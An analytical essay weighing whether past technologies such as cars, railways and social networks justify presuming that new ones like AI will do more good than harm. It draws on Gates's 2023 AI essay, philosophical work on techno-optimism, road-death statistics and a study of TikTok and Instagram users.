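# Do Past Technologies Show That New Ones Turn Out for the Better?

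## The argument from past innovations

When people worry about a new technology, others often point to past ones. Cars caused crashes, social networks spread harassment and rumour, and rockets carried warheads as well as satellites. Societies kept all three, coped with the damage and, as the argument usually goes, ended up better off, so the new technology deserves the benefit of the doubt too. The conclusion is a *presumption of benefit*, the default belief that a new technology will do more good than harm unless somebody shows otherwise.

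Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made the argument at length in a July 2023 essay on his blog GatesNotes, *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. He discussed common fears about artificial intelligence (faked videos before an election, faster hacking, lost jobs, biased answers, pupils who never learn to write) and compared several of them to earlier episodes. Electronic calculators worried mathematics teachers in the 1970s and 1980s, and email brought Nigerian prince scams, which most people learned to recognise. His main example was the car. Gates wrote that the first crash came soon after the first automobiles, but "we didn't ban cars", and people instead introduced speed limits, safety standards, licences and laws against drunk driving. He said people had "come out better off in the end" with cars, as with personal computers and the internet. He concluded that the best reason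 for confidence about AI is that "we have done it before".

Gates opposed a temporary halt to AI, but he still wanted action, including new laws, more expertise inside governments and perhaps a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also limited the argument to the AI of the day, excluding any future system that could learn any subject or task. By August 2026, he saw "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course, as Axios reported in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026).

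### Four claims in one passage

Passages like the one about cars conflate four claims: that past technologies were good on balance, that the next one probably will be, that past alarms were false, and that societies correct harms as they appear. A person can accept any one of these and doubt the others, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

Showing that past technologies were good on balance requires a *tally*, a sum of each technology's gains and harms. Two things make this sum difficult. The first is the *externality*, a gain or harm that falls on people who did not choose to buy or use the product, as when smoke from a neighbour's bonfire ruins the washing next door. A tally of only customers' gains and harms would miss it. The second is the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the technology, including what people would have used instead. If a taxi brings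 someone home in ten minutes and she would otherwise have taken a thirty-minute bus, the taxi saves her twenty minutes, even if walking would have taken two hours.

The claim that technologies turn out for the better can be about each technology or about all of them added together. Optimists usually fall back on the second version. Oxford University Press' *A Critical Attitude to Technology* describes them as admitting that some technologies were not beneficial while holding that modern technology as a whole has brought enormous benefits. This version is easier to defend but much less useful for judging a new technology. Suppose one invention is worth +100 on some scale and nine others are worth −5 each. The total is +55, so technology has been good on balance, but nine of the ten inventions did harm, and that matters to someone judging an eleventh.

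The claim that the next technology will probably be good depends on a rate of success, which has to be calculated from a *reference class*, the group of past cases used to estimate a new case's chances. A couple who want to know how long their new kitchen will take can look at other kitchens in the street or at their builder's last five jobs, and the two groups may give very different answers. Gates's class contains cars, computers and the internet. In the same essay he also discusses nuclear weapons, and credits the non-proliferation regime, despite its faults, with preventing the all-out war that his generation feared. This is a different sort of success from the one he describes for cars, because it consists of something that has not happened.

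Cases of that sort involve a *tail risk*, a small chance of a loss large enough to outweigh everything else. A homeowner who cancels her fire insurance might save $1,500 a year. After twenty years without a fire she has saved $30,000, but those years are very little evidence of whether she was wise, because a single fire would destroy the house. Although a long run of good outcomes is decent evidence about ordinary losses, it is poor evidence about rare, enormous ones.

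Judging whether past alarms were false requires a list of what people predicted at the time, in terms precise enough to check. Where the harm did not occur, it also requires a way to tell a mistaken warning from one that people heeded. Cars are a poor example of a false alarm, because people who feared crashes were right, and speed limits exist because the danger was real. The claim that alarms were false is also in tension with the claim that societies correct harms, since a harm that had to be corrected was real. An argument that uses both claims needs to specify which harms each one covers.

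*Correction* is the process by which people notice a harm, trace it to its cause and reduce it by rules, redesign or replacement. Evidence for it consists mostly of when the harm began, when someone noticed, when a remedy took hold, and how much damage was done in between. Gates lists the remedies for cars but gives no dates, and whether the words "as they appear" are accurate depends on those dates. In Georgia Tech's *Fears, Promises, and Emerging Tech*, Gloria Calhoun, who studies the history of telegraph and telephone networks, describes how slow correction can be. Overhead wires in Montreal blocked firefighters from reaching burning buildings, and the poles were rotting. City leaders tried for thirty years to put the wires underground, and the work finally went ahead when fire insurers threatened to stop covering the city centre. The case supports the optimist, since Montreal did correct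 the harm, but it took three decades even though the hazard was visible and an industry had money at stake in removing it. There is less reason to expect correction when a harm is invisible or causes no particular group a financial loss.

Gates bases his conclusion mainly on how people have corrected the harms of past technologies. Even if all his evidence that people reduced the car's harms is correct, it does not establish whether the car was good on balance, because a society can steadily reduce a harm and the total harm can still outweigh the benefits. It also does not establish how the next technology will turn out, unless that technology's harms also leave time for a remedy.

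### What "for the better" means

People also disagree about what "better" means. In *Techno-Optimism* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher tried to define techno-optimism strictly enough to argue about. On his account, a techno-optimist believes that "the good prevails over the bad", now or in the future, and that technology plays a key part in bringing this about. He calls this the preponderance view. Its threshold is that the world, or humanity's share of it, contains more good than bad.

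Danaher considered and rejected a weaker definition, on which an optimist merely thinks that technology improves things. If the world were mostly bad and the only future change were that each person got one more ice cream a week, things would improve, but it would be odd to call that a ground for optimism. The definition could require a *substantial* improvement, but then somebody has to say how much is substantial, and Danaher thinks that any figure short of the threshold itself would be arbitrary. He also objects that "better" always means better than one of many other possible worlds, so a person could turn from optimist to pessimist by choosing a different comparison.

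Peter Königs, another philosopher, replied in the same journal that the definition excludes people who are obviously techno-optimists. Someone who firmly believes that technology will make the world much better is a techno-optimist, whatever she thinks about the overall balance of good and evil, and even if she has no view on it. The problem is worse for single technologies, because a person can be hopeful about gene editing without thinking it will tip that balance. Königs also argues that the practical reason for asking is to decide whether to speed technology up, regulate it or stop it, which requires knowing whether it will make things better or worse.

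Because nobody knows in advance whether a technology will improve things, Königs asks whether the whole range of possible outcomes, each with its probability, is favourable, meaning that people should prefer the technology's arrival to the status quo. In one of his examples, a technology has roughly an 80 per cent chance of doing good overall and a 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction. Königs classes anyone who believes those odds as a pessimist, even though they think the technology will probably do good, and he is surely right. If the gain is *G* and the loss is *L*, and we weight each by its probability, the prospect is favourable only when 0.8*G* is greater than 0.2*L*, that is, when the loss is less than four times the gain. Extinction would be a greater loss than that, so a presumption in favour of the next technology can be mistaken even if that technology will probably be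 good.

In an argument about cars or rockets, "for the better" is better understood as improvement, since people who praise the car don't mean that it made existence worthwhile. But Danaher's objection about comparisons still applies to this sense, and Königs's talk of the status quo does not fully answer it. Railways, trams and bicycles would have kept changing after 1900 without the car, so a comparison with the world of 1900 would credit the car with some of what they might have done. The comparison has to be with how the world would have developed without the car, which nobody observed.

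### Danaher's premises and his modest conclusion

Danaher then identifies four premises an optimist would have to establish. The facts premise describes how things are or will be, and the values premise gives the criteria for judging those facts. The evaluation premise states that, by those criteria, the good probably prevails. The technology premise states that technology probably plays a key role in bringing this about. Danaher uses these premises to set out the leading case for optimism about the present, the psychologist Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Pinker's facts are trends over some 250 to 300 years, and nearly all of them are improvements by his values, which include long life, low child mortality, equal rights, wealth and less pollution. Pinker is more guarded about the technology premise than people who cite him, since he treats inventions as the immediate cause of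 the gains but credits reason, science and humanism with making the inventions possible.

Danaher sets five critiques against arguments of this form:

- The *values critique* is that people disagree about what counts as good. More income and more choice look like gains to one person and clutter to another.
- The *treadmill critique* is that people adjust to each gain and soon feel no better off.
- The *unsustainability critique* is that growth uses up finite resources, so the good times must end. A more cosmic version appeals to entropy.
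- The *insufficiency critique* is that devices alone do not produce good outcomes, because people can turn them to good or ill.
- The *irrationality critique* is that nobody knows enough about future technology to justify optimism about it.

Danaher answers the values critique by pointing to gains on so many values at once that disagreement about them hardly matters, a strategy he calls "pluralistic overwhelm". It works rather well for three centuries of human welfare, if the trends are right. It works badly for a single invention whose gains and harms are of different kinds, such as hours saved and lives lost. Someone then has to decide how many hours saved make up for a life lost, and the values critique applies in full. He answers the treadmill objection by pointing out that longer lives and less absolute poverty are still good after people get used to them. Only satisfaction and other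 feelings seem open to that objection.

The dispute over resources is partly about what to count, and both sides cite real figures. Optimists cite the aluminium drinks can, which weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. Critics reply that the weight of one can is the wrong figure, and that total use of most resources has kept rising, with carbon emissions the worst case.

Danaher mostly accepts the insufficiency objection. He grants that few people would call the nuclear bomb the start of an era of hope, and that material technology cannot ground optimism by itself. A society also needs institutions that produce ideas, choose among them and turn them into things. Markets select for profit and democracies for popularity, and neither selects specifically for what makes the good prevail. If licensing and speed limits made the car, Gates's example, tolerable, then the legislatures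 that passed them deserve part of the credit, and the car's history is evidence about the next technology only where similarly strong institutions are ready to deal with it.

Danaher regards the irrationality critique as the most serious and, as far as prediction goes, unanswerable. Forecasters tend to project smooth trends from a past in which invention came in bursts, with long pauses and a good deal of luck. He replies that ignorance undercuts confident pessimism just as much, which is fair. A sceptic who moves from "the optimists cannot know" to "it will go badly" makes the same mistake.

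This leaves a modest optimism about human agency. Danaher concludes that it is reasonable to believe technology could help the good to prevail, and that whether it does depends partly on what people do together. He argues that believing they can succeed makes people more likely to act, so they should cultivate that belief and act on it. The link from belief to action is the weak step, because his evidence comes from studies of individuals, including patients with HIV or breast cancer and people who idealise their romantic partners, and these tell us little about how parliaments and industries behave. Even if the link holds, the argument gives people a reason to work at making a technology turn out well, but no probability that it will, so it cannot support a presumption of benefit.

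### Kranzberg's first law

People who want to avoid taking sides often quote the first law in the historian Melvin Kranzberg's *Technology and History* (1986): "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." He meant that inventions often have consequences far beyond their immediate purpose, and that the same invention can have quite different results in different settings. He described his laws as "a series of truisms" in a 1985 address to the Society for the History of Technology, according to The Frailest Thing's *Kranzberg’s Six Laws of Technology, a Metaphor, and a Story*.

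Kranzberg's first law is a useful warning against carrying a verdict from one country or decade to another. It doesn't show how often technologies turn out well, and it doesn't imply that gains and harms cancel out or that nobody can add them up. Nor does it mean that everything depends on the user, though Calhoun comes close to that reading when she says that people should focus on use more than on the technology itself. Schatzberg and Vinsel (2018), in *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws*, read the law as saying that technology is morally ambiguous but not neutral, because it already contains human values, both good and evil. They think Kranzberg's examples, which include DDT, the factory and air pollution, do little to explain the law and serve mainly to defend technological progress against its critics.

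### Five hard cases

Judging whether the optimist is right about a particular technology requires tallying its benefits and harms. Five technologies with mixed records are good tests because each is hard to tally for a different reason. With cars, much of the harm falls on people outside the car, and the total depends on which externalities are counted. Social networks challenge the usual assumption that people value what they use, since some users would prefer that the product did not exist. The largest possible harm from rockets, a nuclear war fought with missiles, has never happened and so appears in no casualty figures. Leaded petrol and CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, form a single case because both were on sale for decades before scientists had measured the full extent of the damage, and an early tally would have left most of it out. With nuclear power,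 fear of its harms kept some reactors from being useful to anyone, and a fair count has to include what people burned instead.

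## Automobiles: how the total depends on what is counted

Gates made the car his main example. Researchers have studied its harms and benefits for decades but have rarely put the two together. One recent group added up the deaths and deliberately left out the benefits. Another measured what owners think their cars are worth but did not count the cars' effects on other people.

### Sixty million deaths and $11,197 a year

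*Car harm*, a 2024 review by Miner, Smith and colleagues, gives the highest total. It estimates that cars and the system around them, including roads, fuel supply and government policy, have killed 60 to 80 million people since the late nineteenth century, about as many as died in the two world wars. Crashes account for most of these deaths, with 26 to 40 million in the twentieth century and another 28 or 29 million between 2000 and 2022. Air pollution from traffic adds 6 to 9 million, and lead from fuel, batteries and paint adds 0.9 to 5.7 million. The review estimates the pollution deaths indirectly, so they are less certain than the recent crash figures.

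The total includes people who died in crashes involving motorcycles, buses and lorries as well as cars. It leaves out deaths from noise, lack of exercise and the deliberate use of vehicles as weapons, because Miner and colleagues had too little data to include them.

The review leaves out the benefits by design. It acknowledges that cars connect remote towns and carry people who cannot walk far, but it does not weigh these gains against the deaths, on the grounds that decades of research and policy have given the harms too little attention. That is a reasonable choice for a review of harms, but it means that 60 to 80 million is a gross figure. It does not subtract the patients whom an ambulance reached in time, or the people who would have been killed by a horse or a tram if there had been no cars.

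In *The value of car ownership and use in the United States*, Moody, Farr and colleagues (2021) measured *willingness to accept*, the smallest payment for which a person would give something up. They found that people would need $11,197 on average to go without their car for a year. According to Somers, in *Car access more than tripled in value during early COVID-19*, 4,022 people in Chicago, Dallas, Seattle and Washington answered questions that asked them to choose between keeping their car for no payment and giving it up for a year for a sum that the researchers varied at random. For example, 30 per cent of people might take $5,000 and 60 per cent might take $10,000. With enough offers of different sizes, researchers can estimate how acceptance rises with the payment and calculate the average price.

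Asking people to make a choice at a stated price works better than asking them to name a figure, which most of us do badly, but the answers still depend on circumstances. In the early months of the pandemic, the average owner wanted $3,300 to go without a car for a month, compared with $933 in normal times. Some of that difference may come from the wording, since $933 is exactly a twelfth of the yearly figure, and going without a car for a single month may be harder to arrange, per month, than going without one for a year. Even so, the amount owners want depends partly on their alternatives, and it can triple when buses start to look dangerous.

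Subtracting one of these totals from the other would make no sense, even if everyone agreed on the value of a life in dollars. Miner and colleagues cover every kind of motor vehicle worldwide over more than a century, while Moody and colleagues cover one car for one year in four American cities. The survey also asked owners what their own cars were worth to them, so the $11,197 excludes the harm that driving does to other people, such as pedestrians. But some of the dead were drivers who knew the risk and may have allowed for it when valuing their cars, so subtracting every death could count part of the harm twice.

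The survey asked how much one person would need to be paid to live without a car while everyone else kept theirs and the shops, schools and offices stayed where they were. Most Americans are rational to buy a car, Joanna Moody said in Streetsblog California's *The real reason why drivers are convinced they can't do without cars* (2020), but "that's because we've built the system to be that way". Some of the $11,197 therefore reflects the disadvantage of not having a car when everyone else does. The survey did not ask whether owners would prefer a world in which nobody had one, a question researchers have put more directly to users of social networks.

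For a single country and year, the units can at least be made to match. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), the official US series, lists 36,355 road deaths and about 276 million registered vehicles in 2019. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, a study for the US road safety regulator, value each death at about $11.3 million, most of it for lost quality of life. At that value, crash deaths cost about $1,480 per vehicle per year. Somers reports that households spend $9,300 a year on their cars, which leaves owners about $1,900 better off than if they had no car. Crash deaths alone would cancel more than three-quarters of that gain, without counting injuries or exhaust fumes.

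But Simons and colleagues also give a narrower value of $1.6 million per death, which covers lost earnings, legal bills and similar expenses but not the loss of life itself. On that basis the deaths cost about $210 per vehicle, and most of the owners' gain remains. This calculation is rough, partly because the $9,300 may cover more than one car per household. Still, choosing a different reasonable way to value a death can change the cost sevenfold.

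### Deaths and death rates

The latest global figures come from the World Health Organization's statement *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed*, released on 20 July 2026. It estimates that 1.16 million people died on the roads in 2025 and that the global death rate had fallen by 21 per cent since 2011, even though the world had added more than a billion motor vehicles. The number of deaths had fallen by only 9 per cent.

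WHO's own headline left out the word "rate", and others repeated the mistake. The road safety organisation iRAP first announced in *WHO new data* that deaths had fallen by 21 per cent. It later corrected the page to say that deaths had fallen by 9 per cent and deaths per head of population by 21 per cent. The Associated Press also reported a 21 per cent fall in deaths, in *Road deaths have declined globally since 1990 except in poorer countries* (2026). The two percentages are consistent because the world's population grew by about 15 per cent over the period, and 0.91 divided by 1.15 is about 0.79.

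The death rate per person measures the danger an average person faces, so it is the better evidence that societies are getting the harm under control. A tally of good and harm should use the total number of deaths, because a death does not matter less when more people are alive. Deaths per vehicle would show the most favorable trend, because the number of vehicles has grown much faster than the population.

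The fall in the number of deaths is also small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. On the same day that WHO published its figures, a study in the *Lancet Public Health* put deaths in 2023 at 1.34 million, according to The Star's *Road crashes claim 1.34 million lives yearly* (2026). That is some 180,000 more than WHO's figure for 2025, whereas the 9 per cent fall since 2011 amounts to about 115,000 deaths a year. Some countries lack complete records, so researchers fill the gaps with estimates. Both groups agree that the trend is downward, and the *Lancet* study found that death rates had dropped by more than 30 per cent since 1990.

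### The horse as the alternative

Defenders of the car often reply that horses were worse. *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (Morris, 2007) begins with an 1898 international city planning conference in New York, whose delegates found the problem of horse manure so hopeless that they went home after three days instead of ten. New York and Brooklyn had at least 150,000 horses in 1880, which produced three to four million pounds of manure a day. By one estimate, three billion flies hatched in manure every day in American cities in 1900. Studies have linked surges in flies to outbreaks of typhoid and deadly infant diarrhoea. The horses suffered too, and the average streetcar horse lived barely two years.

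Morris also argues that horse traffic was deadlier than cars are now. Horses and horse-drawn vehicles killed 200 people in New York in 1900, and cars killed 344 in 2003. He puts the death rate per head about 75 per cent higher in 1900, but populations of roughly 3.4 million in 1900 and 8.1 million in 2003 would make the difference closer to 40 per cent. Chicago had 16.9 horse-related deaths for every 10,000 horse-drawn vehicles in 1916, nearly seven times the rate per car in 1997.

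The result depends heavily on the choice of 1997. In 1916, the United States had about 21.5 road deaths per 10,000 motor vehicles, according to the Federal Highway Administration's series. That figure is national and Chicago's is for one city, so the comparison is rough, but the cars that were replacing horses seem to have been at least as deadly as the horses. Cars became safer over the next eighty years, but horse traffic would probably have become somewhat safer too, and doctors would certainly have saved more of the injured.

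The comparison between horses and cars in 1909 also depends on whether one counts total deaths or deaths per mile. A newspaper article from the period, reprinted in Click Americana's *Automobiles were the safest way to travel back in 1910*, told readers that horses had killed three times as many people as cars in the previous year. In 1949, the American carmakers' association claimed in the newspaper item *More Accidents With Horses* that horses had killed 30 people per 100 million miles of travel in 1909, against seven for motor vehicles forty years later. Both claims were probably about right. Horses travelled about 13 billion miles in 1909, so the carmakers' rate implies 3,900 deaths, a little over three times the 1,174 people who died in motor traffic. Horses killed more people because they travelled five times as far. Motor vehicles covered only 2.6 billion miles that year, and their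 death rate was 45 per 100 million miles, one and a half times the rate for horses.

By 1949 motor vehicles had become far safer per mile than horses, but Americans drove so much that more than 30,000 died on the roads that year. Morris similarly concedes that pollution from cars may well do more total harm than pollution from horses did, because travel has grown so much, even though horses were much worse per mile.

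Historians disagree about how dangerous horses were. Steamthing's *Miles per oat* (2008), a blog post by a critic who had just reviewed a history of working horses, describes the dispute. Clay McShane and Joel Tarr concluded that horse-drawn vehicles caused more accidents per vehicle than motor vehicles did later. Ann Norton Greene replied that accident statistics from before the twentieth century are scarce, and that she found it hard to believe that wagons moving at two to five miles an hour were much deadlier than cars. McShane explained in a comment on the post that his figures were deaths reported by New York's Board of Health, most of them caused by kicks and bites. He added that officials always attributed an accident to the larger moving object, so a drunk who stumbled in front of a wagon counted as a victim of the horse. The evidence favours McShane and Tarr, but it does not settle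 how many lives the car saved by replacing the horse.

A fair picture of cities without the car also has to include the electric streetcar as well as the horse. Morris notes that the streetcar had already replaced the horse as the main form of city transport when the car arrived, and that New York had made great progress in cleaning its streets from the 1890s.

### Fogel and the next-best transport

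The best-known attempt to estimate what a transport technology added over the next-best option concerns railways. Before the 1960s, historians generally held that railways had been indispensable to American growth. In a 1964 book, the economist Robert Fogel asked how much lower US national income would have been in 1890 if the economy had had no long-distance railways and had adjusted to their absence as efficiently as possible. He called this difference the *social saving*.

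The social saving of railways is the estimated cost of moving the goods they carried by the next-best means, minus what the railways charged. If a town sends 100 tons of grain by rail at $2 a ton, and a canal would charge $3, the social saving is 100 × ($3 − $2) = $100. This slightly overstates what the town would lose without the railway, because at the higher price it would ship less grain and do something else with its land. Fogel acknowledged that his figure was too high for this reason.

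Fogel's alternative was a country of canals, rivers and wagons. Wagons were expensive, and he reckoned that farming would pay only within about forty miles of navigable water. According to National Review, 76 per cent of the farmland of 1890 was already that close to a waterway. Fogel also imagined new canals where they would have made sense. He concluded that the railway had raised output per head in 1890 by only a few per cent, according to Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?*. That is a large gain for one invention, but the country would have grown without it.

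Many historians disliked the whole idea of inventing a past that did not happen, while economists had more specific objections. McClelland (1968), in *Railroads, American Growth, and the New Economic History*, argued that the measurements made by Fogel and Albert Fishlow "bear no direct relationship" to what they claimed to measure. Fogel's method also assumes that the economy could have switched smoothly to canals, with the right ones dug in the right places and no workers or capital left idle. Because it compares costs in a single year, it can miss slower effects, such as how railways influenced where people built factories and towns. This omission matters a great deal for cars, which changed where people live.

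Fogel's question is useful even to readers who reject his figure. Moody and colleagues measured the value of a car in a city where almost nothing else had adjusted to its absence, while Fogel tried to measure the value of railways in a country where everything had adjusted smoothly to their absence. The car's contribution, compared with a century of better trams, trains, buses and bicycles, probably lies between the answers these two approaches would give. It would be well below what today's drivers would demand to give up their cars, but the range is wide, and optimists and critics can each pick the end that suits them.

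### How long the rules took

Gates's case is mainly about correction, and the American record of it is unusually long. These are selected years from the Federal Highway Administration's series:

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 1,174 | 45.33 |
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 14.00 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
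| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

A mile of driving was about 97 per cent less likely to kill someone in 2024 than in 1909, which is evidence for the view that new technologies turn out for the better.

It is harder to say how much federal safety rules contributed to the fall in deaths per mile. Congress passed the main vehicle safety law in 1966, a year after the consumer advocate Ralph Nader published a famous attack on the car industry. The first national standards for new cars took effect in 1968. But the death rate per mile had already fallen by 88 per cent between 1909 and 1966, or about 3.6 per cent a year. Between 1966 and 2014 it fell by about 3.3 per cent a year, so the long-term trend shows no clear break when the law was passed.

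The trend in the years around the law is a better argument for it. The rate had stopped falling and rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966. It then fell to 3.25 by 1976, about 5 per cent a year. But part of that drop came in 1974, when a fuel shortage reduced driving and the country had a new national speed limit.

Simons and colleagues estimated the effect more directly, by combining studies of how well seat belts, airbags and other devices work in real crashes. They found that these devices saved more than 860,000 lives in the United States between 1968 and 2019. They credit 552,174 of those lives, or 64 per cent, to the federal standards, and the rest to carmakers who fitted the equipment voluntarily. But when the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, announced the results in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, it credited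 its standards with all 860,000.

Even the larger estimate leaves much of the improvement unexplained. In 2019 the devices saved about 40,000 lives, so without them some 76,000 people would have died, or 2.3 for every 100 million miles, still less than half the 1966 rate. Better roads, faster medical care, less drunk driving and lower speeds presumably account for much of the rest, and some of those changes also resulted from rules.

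The safety standards were plainly worth having. Simons and colleagues estimate that the equipment, including the extra fuel to carry it, cost just over $1 trillion over 52 years. They put the benefits at $17.3 trillion if lost quality of life is counted and $3.7 trillion if it is not. Whether the car itself does more good than harm can depend on the value placed on a life, but the benefits of the safety equipment exceed its cost under either valuation. Simons and colleagues were assessing their own agency's work, but their errors would have to be very large to reverse that result.

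Making cars safer took a long time. The highway agency's figures add up to about 1.5 million American road deaths between 1900 and the end of 1966. William Phelps Eno devised the stop sign and the one-way street around 1900 to control horse-drawn vehicles, but national rules on how to build a safe car took two-thirds of a century. People were then slow to use the safety equipment. Fewer than 15 per cent of Americans wore a seat belt in 1983, fifteen years after the first standards, and New York became the first state to require it in 1984. Use passed 80 per cent only by 2007.

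Gains in road safety can also be reversed. The US road death rate rose by more than a quarter between 2014 and 2021, and Miner and colleagues think the popularity of heavy, tall vehicles is part of the reason. They cite an American study in which a child hit by an SUV was eight times as likely to die as one hit by an ordinary car. Deaths have since declined, but the Associated Press reported an official estimate of about 36,600 for 2025, still above the 32,744 of 2014.

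### Who gets the gains and who gets hurt

The American record is a favourable case to generalise from, because the United States had the money to rebuild its roads and replace its cars. According to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026), 92 per cent of road deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries. DevelopmentAid's *Road safety and traffic accidents*, using WHO's 2023 status report, reports that high-income countries have about 16 per cent of the world's people, 28 per cent of its vehicles and 8 per cent of its road deaths. Low-income countries have 9 per cent of the people, less than 1 per cent of the vehicles and 13 per cent of the deaths. Low-income countries therefore have nearly three times as many road deaths per person as high-income countries, and at least 45 times as many per vehicle.

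An optimist could argue, with some justification, that poorer countries are at an earlier point on the path that America took. Ten countries halved their road deaths in the decade to 2021, and they could draw on existing inventions such as the seat belt. But not all regions appear to be following that path. Over the same decade, deaths fell by 36 per cent in WHO's European region and by 2 per cent in its South-East Asian region, but rose by 17 per cent in its African region. Many countries have still not enforced known and fairly cheap remedies, such as good motorcycle helmets, which cut a rider's risk of dying in a crash more than sixfold.

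Within each country, the people killed on the roads were often not in a car. WHO estimates that pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists make up more than half of road deaths. Motorcyclists alone are nearly a third, but they chose to use a motor vehicle, so they are not bystanders in quite the same sense as the others. Miner and colleagues estimate that 43 per cent of those killed in 2019 were walking, cycling or using a wheelchair, while WHO's figures seem to imply something closer to a quarter. On either estimate, hundreds of thousands of people a year die in traffic without having been in or on a motor vehicle.

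Pollution is also unevenly distributed. Miner and colleagues cite research finding that wealthier people drive more and so produce more exhaust, while poorer people and ethnic minorities breathe a disproportionate share of it. Old lead batteries go mainly to places with few cars, where workers break them apart and people who don't own the vehicles are exposed to the lead. The survey that produced the $11,197 did not include those people, and no estimate of what a car is worth includes the payment they would need to accept the harm.

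## Social networks: when users would prefer that the product did not exist

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) asked social media users a question that the car survey left out, whether they would prefer that nobody had the product. The study offered more than 1,000 American college students money to leave TikTok or Instagram. The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave for four weeks, but would have paid $24 for everyone on campus to leave together.

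The economists call this a *product market trap*, in which people use a product because others do, though they would prefer that it did not exist. Economists usually treat people's choice of a product as proof that it benefits them. If that is wrong for social media, the fact that billions of people use it does not show that they are better off.

### How the experiment worked

Bursztyn and colleagues ran the TikTok part in July 2023 and the rest in August and September, with students from 365 universities. The final sample included 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users and 272 users of navigation apps such as Google Maps. It also included 336 students who did not use TikTok and 25 who did not use Instagram.

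People have no reason to think hard about a hypothetical price for an app, so the researchers offered real money. Each student chose repeatedly between keeping an account and deactivating it for four weeks for a stated sum, until her answers showed the least she would accept to within $20. The students knew that a computer would draw a random offer and that one student at each university might receive it. If the offer was above her minimum, she would deactivate her account and get the full offer, and if it was below, she would keep her account and get nothing.

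Under these rules a student gains nothing by lying. Suppose she would need $50. If she asks for $80 and the computer draws $60, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she claims that $30 is enough and the computer draws $40, she gives up something worth $50 to her for $40. Eighty-seven per cent of the students correctly answered a question testing whether they understood this.

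The students valued four weeks in different situations, and these are the averages:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves and everyone else stays | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| She leaves, and the researchers have asked other students to leave too | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| The whole campus leaves, including her | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| The whole campus leaves (average of users and non-users) | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |

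In the campus-wide question, a student "paid" by turning down cash. She chose between having everyone leave the app, herself included, and leaving things as they were while receiving a sum of money. The researchers promised to pay the other students just enough to make them willing to leave, so she had no reason to worry about making them worse off. If she went back to the app, the deactivation would end for everybody, so she could not keep using it while the others were off it.

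About 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would have preferred that their app did not exist. The median TikTok user would have paid $10 for the app to disappear, while the median Instagram user would have had to be paid $10 to accept its disappearance. The evidence for a trap is therefore clear for TikTok but roughly balanced for Instagram.

Non-users, who would have paid $65 on average, made up nearly half of the TikTok sample behind the $43 figure, but only about a third of the students who began the survey. Weighting users and non-users by their shares at the start lowers the figure to about $38.

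### Why the same student gives two answers

The two values differ because they use different comparisons. Suppose a campus where nobody has TikTok is worth zero to the average user. She would pay $24 for that, so her present situation, in which she and everyone else use the app, is worth −$24. She would want $55 to be the only one to leave, so being the only one without it is worth −$24 − $55 = −$79. She can't bring about a campus without TikTok on her own, so she can only choose between −$24 and −$79, and it is rational for her to keep the app. The same calculation for Instagram gives −$6 and −$53.

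Bursztyn and colleagues put this more generally. Let *u*(1, *X*) be a person's well-being when she uses the app and a share *X* of other people do too, and *u*(0, *X*) her well-being when she doesn't use it but they do. The usual measure of a product's value is *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*). The value of the product's existence is *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, 0), since the alternative is that nobody has it. The two measures differ by *u*(0, *X*) − *u*(0, 0), the effect on someone who stays off the app while others use it. This externality is close to zero for most products, so the two measures agree, but it is large for TikTok.

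The $55 measures what one person would lose if TikTok closed her account, which is useful to a company deciding what it could charge. A tally of whether technologies turned out for the better should use the −$24, because it measures how much better or worse off the app's existence makes the average user on a campus.

Google Maps served as a check on whether students simply disliked technology companies or the wording pushed them towards negative answers. In either case, they should have rated Maps negatively too. Instead, they placed a large positive value on its existence, and only 5 per cent said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57 per cent for TikTok and 58 per cent for Instagram. But the value of Maps was also lower on the campus-wide question than on the individual one, although students have no obvious reason to fear missing out on maps. Some of the drop for TikTok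 and Instagram may therefore come from a general distaste for phones or large companies. Distaste does not explain all of it, because the drop for Instagram was significantly bigger than the drop for Maps.

The researchers also asked users who wished an app did not exist why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, given by 76 per cent of the Instagram group and 40 per cent of the TikTok group. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction, which is a different problem because it would remain even if all of a user's friends left the app.

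The $39 and $37 figures don't quite fit the theory. If students stayed only to keep up with one another, the apps should have lost most of their value once the researchers asked everyone else to leave, but they kept more than two-thirds of it. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students might enjoy being among the few who still have access. If so, persuading part of a campus to quit would still leave the other users with a reason to stay.

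### How much weight the result can bear

The campus-wide deactivation never took place. The researchers told students that it might go ahead if the study recruited two-thirds of a university's students, but the company that found the participants had signed up only about 7 per cent of undergraduates at the average college in the sample. Bursztyn and colleagues concede that their approach may come close to deception. The Instagram and Maps groups put the chance of reaching the threshold at about 45 per cent, so they thought their answers might count. Those who gave a higher chance gave answers at least as negative as those of the others.

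A more serious problem is that only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users were willing to take part, and some of the rest refused because they didn't want to be without the app. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who took part. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47 per cent, which is a large share but not a majority.

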